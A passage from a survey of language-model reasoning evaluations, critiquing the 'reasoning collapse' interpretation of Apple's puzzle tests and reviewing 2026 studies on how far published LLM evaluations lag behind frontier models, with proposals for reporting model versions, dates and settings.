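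The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model has to keep count but hardly has to plan. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the safety rule never matters. Shojaee and colleagues had a point when they said that a boat for four makes the puzzle less suitable for testing planning.

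Gemini had the most difficulty with five pairs and a boat for three, which is the most pairs that a boat of that size can get across. Very few sequences of crossings solve this puzzle. It was harder for Gemini than a puzzle with 100 pairs, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty here.

The same problem affects comparisons between Apple's puzzles. Lawsen points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while finding the shortest solution to a large Blocks World puzzle is a hard search problem. (The comment quotes an instruction to find the "minimum" sequence. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence.)

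### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Listing all 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000 tokens. The models answered in under 5,000 tokens, and Lawsen reports "very high accuracy".

The comment gives neither scores nor the number of trials per model, and according to a footnote there were too few trials for good statistics. The result is still believable, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. But that means the models could have recalled the program, so the result shows little about whether they can work out a method for themselves.

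Shojaee and colleagues make a similar argument for not allowing tools. They compare the models to a student asked to integrate by hand in a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. But a student who writes down a correct general method and then makes an arithmetic mistake on the 400th line has also shown some understanding. Asking a model to list the moves tests whether it can carry out a method accurately for a long time, while asking it to write a program tests whether it can state one. The dispute over the ARC games was also about which of a model's normal aids a test should allow.

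Both of the solution procedures in Apple's experiment were of limited use, which weakens what looks like the best evidence that the models could not follow a method. The Tower of Hanoi procedure was the well-known recursive solution, which the models could probably already produce. The Checker Jumping procedure was a search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to do the searching, so the prompt saves very little work.

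*LEAD* (2026) is better designed for this purpose. It provides the optimal strategy for both puzzles and requires the new position after every move, so a badly chosen move can be distinguished from a mistake in tracking the pieces.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, published results for six models on nine kinds of puzzle, without tools. Three of Apple's puzzles were among them. The newer models generally lasted longer, but no model was best at everything:

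- In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro failed there.
- In River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable, while the others often failed from the second level on.
- In Checker Jumping, GPT-5 Pro lasted longest, and some models failed as early as the second level.

Utsho and colleagues still describe the pattern as "reasoning collapse". They also record a "collapse" when a model's answer is incomplete or their program can't read it, so some of these failures may be formatting problems.

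In their benchmark of algorithmic tasks, Srivastava and colleagues set the size of each Hanoi puzzle so that the answer would fit. Most open models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. On a seven-disk puzzle, reasoning models typically made their first mistake at move 89 of 127, compared with move 23 for ordinary models.

Without tools, overall accuracy across the study's 44 benchmark tasks fell by 17% for GPT-5, 16% for GPT-5-mini and 44% for GPT-5-nano. The effect on the Tower of Hanoi alone may be different. But a model that can write and run the standard program doesn't need to list the moves itself, so adding disks makes the puzzle longer without making it harder.

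None of these studies tested GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The strongest of these models play the ARC-AGI-3 games for hundreds of moves, but the screen shows them the result of each move. A model that lists Tower of Hanoi moves without tools has to keep track of the disks itself, so success at the games doesn't guarantee a perfect list of 4,095 moves.

### What the zeros mean

Apple's Hanoi measurements have held up well. Other groups, using different models and prompts, also found that models struggled at similar puzzle sizes. A score of zero from 25 answers is consistent with a true success rate of up to 13%, but this uncertainty barely affects the conclusion. The River Crossing scores for six or more pairs, however, were invalid as measurements of ability.

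"Collapse" is a less accurate description. It suggests that a model's reasoning gives way at some threshold, but part of the steepness comes from drawing the graph by number of disks, when two more disks mean four times as many moves. Igbinedion and colleagues report that o4-mini solved 83% of puzzles with seven disks, 61% with eight and 22% with ten. A constant error rate that gives 83% at seven disks would give 69% at eight and 22% at ten. (The figures are approximate, since some percentages in the same table are impossible with 30 puzzles per size.)

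Utsho and colleagues define the collapse point as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but even a gently declining curve has such a point. They also expect accuracy to decline gradually if a model truly reasons, yet their paper uses the pⁿ formula to explain why Hanoi scores should fall sharply. The drop in reasoning effort is better evidence of a change in behavior, because accumulated slips would not make a model write less.

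The results do not show an absence of reasoning. At any point in the Tower of Hanoi, at most three of the six moves from one peg to another are legal. Claude could not have made 100 legal moves in a row by luck, so it must have kept track of the disks in some way. The failures on short River Crossing puzzles do suggest that particular models planned poorly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in the same year.

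Apple's study also had no human baseline. Few people could dictate 1,023 moves without a board or a pencil, and a fair comparison would need to specify which aids people could use. Whatever their cause, the low scores are a useful warning for anyone who needs a model to produce a thousand exact steps without tools.

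## How far published studies lag behind current models

By the time researchers publish a test of a language model, its developer has often released a better one. When Abe and colleagues compared deduction with abduction in March 2026, for example, the newest models in their study were almost two years old. Three studies from 2026 measured how common such delays are. All three found that the typical paper lags well behind current models, but the size of the lag depends heavily on how one measures it.

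### An audit of 18,574 papers

The largest of the three is *Frontier Lag*, by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor. They searched OpenAlex, a catalog of research papers, for titles from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303 candidates. Of these, 18,574 had tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. For each paper, they compared the best model it tested with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of model ability.

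For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points below Claude Opus 4.5. The best available models gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap amounts to roughly ten months of progress. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, which means the tested models improved more slowly, by roughly 8 points a year.

Gringras and Salahshoor also found that only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could read gave the date of the test. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether that mode was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general, not just the models tested.

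These figures come from the September 2026 revision of the audit. Summaries of the original May version still give different figures, so anyone who quotes the audit should say which version they used.

### How the index compares models

Epoch AI, a research organization, builds the index from 41 benchmarks. Averaging the scores would not work, because few models have taken all the same tests and the older tests no longer separate the best models. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, which are related by

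**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. An old model and a new one may have no test in common, but a third model that shares tests with each links them. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

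The same gap in capability can produce very different gaps in score. Suppose two benchmarks each have a steepness of 0.1 (an invented value), and a model is 10.45 capability points behind the best one. On a hard benchmark where the best model scores 50%, the weaker model would score 26%. On an easier one where the best model scores 95%, it would score 87%. Lagging behind the frontier therefore affects scores most on tests that the best models are only starting to pass.

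Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing scale of AI ability has equal intervals like those on a thermometer. A rise from 130 to 134 may not represent the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 154, so the growth of 4 points a year partly reflects Epoch's statistical assumptions. Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the analysis with two other scales, one of which ranks models by which answers people prefer. The gap was positive and growing on both, so its direction is more certain than its size. A general index is also a limited measure of ability in any one field, since a model built for medicine could score low on it and still diagnose well.

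### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

*Frontier Lag* divides the problem into three parts and doesn't combine them into one score. A paper has a temporal lag if it tests an older model than it could have. It has a tier lag if it tests a cheaper model when a better one from the same family was available, such as GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o. A paper may also leave out settings, such as the reasoning mode, the tools or the prompt.

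The figure for tier lag depends heavily on the release date used for GPT-4. In the 4,014 papers that had a better sibling model available, the median gap to it was 12.63 points. Two models counted as siblings if they came out within 90 days of each other. In nearly two-thirds of the papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were exactly 90 days apart in the dates the researchers used. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which would exclude the pair and lower the median to 8.54 points.

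Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, reported every setting that applied to their model. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, show how much these details can matter. Researchers may have used good settings without reporting them, so an omission doesn't mean the test was poor.

### How much the gap depends on assumptions

Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Many papers also name only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models, and the researchers treated this as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows the results under other assumptions and for parts of the sample.

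| Assumption or group of papers | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Undated tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Undated tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model it offered at the time | 2.21 |
| Every paper that mentions "ChatGPT" without a version left out | 7.49 |
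| Journal articles | 12.63 |
| Preprints | 2.91 |

The gap is positive in every row but ranges from about two months of progress to more than a year. The assumption about ChatGPT has a particularly large effect. The full text of 189 of these papers named the actual model, which was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 of them. The opposite assumption is too generous, because 46 of 75 such tests run after the release of GPT-4o used an older model. If the assumed dates are about right, the true median is probably between 2 and 10 points.

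The gap also grew unevenly, with a median of 2.21 points for papers from 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 onward. Reasoning models arrived at the end of 2024 and quickly improved the performance of the best models, which may explain much of the increase.

The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to select papers, identify the models tested and flag abstracts that made general claims. As a check, two people independently coded a sample. They agreed on the main model in only 72% of the papers that both included, below the standard the researchers had set in advance. The researchers' plan required them to stop and fix the procedure, but they changed the rule afterward and did not repeat the check with two people. DeepSeek also missed about a quarter of the general claims in the sample, so the 52.5% is a corrected estimate. Using only one person's judgments gives 50.2%, and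 using only the other's gives 58.6%, so "about half" is a safe summary.

Even an accurately measured gap would not show that a finding is false. In the survey by Salimi and colleagues, GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4 both scored 87.2% on αNLI, so a study of the older model would have found the same score. On zebra puzzles, however, a study that left out reasoning models would have been badly misleading. *Frontier Lag* reran none of the experiments, but it tested whether papers with negative conclusions had used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. It found no clear difference, so it doesn't support dismissing negative findings as especially out of date.

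The sample covers medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a mixed group of other subjects, but not logic benchmarks specifically. The closest field is scientific reasoning, which had a median gap of 3.09 points. Research on logic benchmarks also tends to appear first as preprints, which had a smaller gap. The typical gap for tests of deduction or induction may therefore be well below 10.45 points, although some papers, such as the one by Abe and colleagues, lag much further behind.

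### Medicine and a sample of 40 papers

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif measured lag in time instead of capability in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research. For the 5,775 that named a usable model, they calculated the time between the newest named model's release and the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in mid-2026.

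The medical study's measure includes the time to write and review a paper, while *Frontier Lag* tries to compare models on the day of the test. A team that tested the best model available and published a year later would have no gap in *Frontier Lag* but a lag of at least four quarters in the medical study.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the work appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40, the developer of at least one tested model had already released a successor.

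Iacono chose the 40 papers for variety, so they can't show how common the problem is across the field. He carried out the project in two days with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and nobody else independently checked his coding, but he published it for every paper, so readers can check it. In one paper, the newest model was already about 287 days old, even though the journal had accepted the paper only three days before publishing it. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were 455 to 722 days old, so a recent date on a preprint doesn't guarantee recent models.

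### Why lag grows by arithmetic

The average lag can grow even if researchers never change their habits. Suppose half of all papers test a model released in the previous quarter, and the other half keep testing the same old model, which its developer stopped updating long ago. After three years, the lag is still one quarter for the first half but has grown by 12 quarters for the second, so the average has risen by six quarters.

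Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by holding each model family's share of papers at its 2023 level. Average lag would then have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. It actually grew by 0.329. The share of the expected growth that researchers avoided by moving to newer models is

**1 − 0.329 / 0.753 = 56%**

with a 95% interval of 50% to 65%. Medical researchers did update their choice of models, but only about half as fast as they would have needed to in order to keep the lag constant.

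Vague model names may exaggerate the growth in lag. The medical study groups ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and the 2,070 papers that named either had a median lag of eight quarters. A 2026 paper that says only "ChatGPT" may have tested a much newer model, as the check in *Frontier Lag* suggests. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the study appears to assume that researchers used a recent version of any model family that was still receiving updates. Papers on GPT-4 had a median lag of only one quarter, although its first version came out in March 2023. If every study had used the earliest version of the models it named, lag would have grown about twice as fast.

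The capability gap can also widen while the delay stays the same, if frontier models start improving faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on Epoch's index since October 2025. The estimate covers one company and is very uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. But if the whole frontier moved at twice its earlier rate, models would gain about 21 points during a ten-month delay instead of 10.

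### Eighteen months in doublings

METR tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The average lag in medicine, eighteen months, is long enough for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. At that rate, if researchers chose a model that could handle one-hour tasks, its successors could handle 32-hour tasks by the time the paper came out.

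This calculation is sensitive to the doubling time. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) found the same long-run rate, 196 days, after changing some of its tasks. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found a doubling time of about a year for models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

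| What the estimate covers | Doubling time | Growth in eighteen months |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly software tasks, latest estimate | 3.6 months | 32-fold |
| Software tasks, long-run trend | 7 months | 6-fold |
| Answers without written reasoning | about 12 months | 3-fold |

GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of only about three minutes when it can't write out its reasoning (last row). This matters for logic tests because the prompts or limits in the studies by Abe and colleagues and in the survey by Salimi and colleagues left no room for a chain of thought. Progress on tests like these may be much slower than on long software projects.

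A longer time horizon also doesn't translate into a higher score on a fixed test. Gemini 2.5 Pro already judges about 139 of 140 short syllogisms correctly, so no later model can do 32 times as well. Even among software tasks, multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't add the same amount of difficulty each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

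Estimates of how fast METR's time horizons double are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

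Medicine also differs from software in how easily answers can be checked. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily when a program can check the answer, as it can for much code and mathematics. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and specialists may still disagree about why. METR's tests suggest that models have progressed less on work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found that none of the evaluations that models designed for them were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Formal logic is closer to software, because a program can check a proof. METR's doubling time is therefore a good reason to repeat an old test, but no one can use it to work out how much to adjust the old score.

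### Reporting the model, date and settings

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI. Its 13 items include the exact model version, the test date, the reason for choosing a cheaper model, the reasoning mode, the tools, the prompt and the number of runs per question. They want journals to reject without review any paper that omits one of three core items: the exact version, whether the claim concerns frontier models or a particular cheaper kind, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these would take most authors about two sentences.

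The proposal is still unsettled. In a separate checklist specification, rejection is based on the version and the test date, and the researchers have not yet reconciled that rule with the proposal's. The date seems worth including, because without it readers can't tell which better models the authors could have used.

Enforcement is a larger problem. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for clinical trials of AI, already requires authors to state the version. Yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the 58 randomized trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify it, versus 83% of studies that compared models with each other. Another checklist will have little effect if editors don't apply it. A paper could also complete all 13 items and still report a bad test on an old model.

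Researchers sometimes can't identify the exact version of the model they tested. Only 7 of the 40 papers in Iacono's audit gave a dated version or something equally precise, and Iacono couldn't tell which version of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro he was using because ChatGPT didn't show it. A product may also pass some requests to a different model. Anthropic redirected some requests for Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 when they triggered its safeguards. Even when a paper names the exact version, others may be unable to test it again because developers retire old versions. Publicly released weights solve that problem, but the strongest models rarely have them.

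### Repeating and renewing tests

Iacono suggests that authors rerun a small part of their test on a newer model before publication. They would choose the cases in advance, focusing on the ones most likely to change the conclusion, and report the new results alongside the original analysis. Only three of his 40 papers had clearly done anything like this.

A rerun on a few questions can detect a large change in accuracy but not a small one. If the new model gets 10 of 20 questions right, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 30% to 70%. That is enough to refute the claim that models almost always fail, but not to show whether a score rose from 45% to 55%. A sample of difficult cases also can't replace the whole test. Iacono acknowledges that nobody has yet checked how well such samples predict the results of a full rerun.

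Rerunning a full study is expensive and can delay publication further, and another model may be out by then. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to frontier models, so that this kind of research doesn't become limited to a few rich laboratories.

Researchers can't rerun a clinical trial on the same patients. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers either commit to the newest model available when they register a trial or treat the model as a replaceable part. But if a hospital switches models halfway through a trial, the overall result describes neither model, so researchers would have to plan for the switch and recruit enough patients to analyze each period separately.

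Renewable tests are more practical for logic, where a program can easily generate fresh problems for every new model, which also reduces contamination. But the new questions need to be as hard as the old ones, and this is easy to get wrong, as GSM-Symbolic did by using larger numbers. Problems from a single generator can also share patterns that a model learns instead of the rules of deduction, as BERT did. Someone also has to keep running the tests, or the results go out of date, as those on ZebraLogic's leaderboard did.

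### Limiting the conclusion to what was tested

The easiest remedy is more specific wording. Iacono recommends writing that a particular version, tested on a particular date under particular settings, achieved a certain score, instead of writing that "LLMs" achieve it. The specific claim stays true when better models arrive. Readers can correct older papers in the same way, as long as the authors named the model.

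If researchers limited every conclusion to the exact models they tested, their work would be of little use to decision-makers. A hospital choosing a model to buy next year, for example, can learn little from a score for one version of GPT-4o. Researchers can justify a broader conclusion by testing models from several developers and generations, or by explaining why a cause they have found should persist. *Frontier Lag* counts a general claim the same whether it rests on a wide range of frontier models or one weak model, so some of the 52.5% of abstracts with general claims may have had good grounds for them.

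### The case for slower research

Iacono argues that some claims go out of date faster than others. Scores, rankings and statements about what AI can't do may no longer hold after the next model release. Findings about whether students trust a chatbot, or how a clinic fits one into its work, may hold for longer, although they also depend on the model. He proposes that authors publish dated scores quickly as preprints, and that journals focus on study design and what the results mean.

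Careful review can catch errors that make a test's results useless, however recent the models tested. Testing a newer model would not reveal these errors. Apple's River Crossing test included puzzles with no solution, so every future model would have scored zero on them too. A wrong answer key similarly marks correct answers as wrong, whichever model is tested.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that in medicine, the choice of model contributes more to the lag than the length of the research. The median age of the models evaluated was 21 months in randomized trials and three months in preprints. But 62% of the trials had evaluated a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among papers on families still receiving updates, trials lagged no further behind than other studies.

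That conclusion is plausible but less secure than it looks. Only 22 trials tested model families that were still receiving updates. If the study treated those trials as using recent versions, as it appears to have done, a trial that began with an early GPT-4 would look almost as current as a preprint that used the latest one. The similarity between trials and preprints would then come partly from how the study measured lag. Still, a team that picks a discontinued model when a current one would do adds to the lag for no scientific benefit.

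Slower research can also look for failures that many models share. One model's mistake may come from a quirk in its training, but a mistake made by models from several developers and generations probably has a more general cause. Even shared failures can disappear. For example, the influence of belief on how models judge short syllogisms is almost gone in the best models. But by describing that influence, Lampinen and colleagues gave later researchers a specific effect to look for in longer arguments.

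Older models with public weights are especially useful for finding the causes of errors. Qu and Gomes could trace errors on problems with distracting sentences to particular layers of Llama 3.3 because they could alter its internal calculations, which outsiders can't do with GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. Their result is little evidence of how often newer models make the same errors, but it suggests which problems to test them on. The developers of those models could also check whether any errors arise at the same stage.
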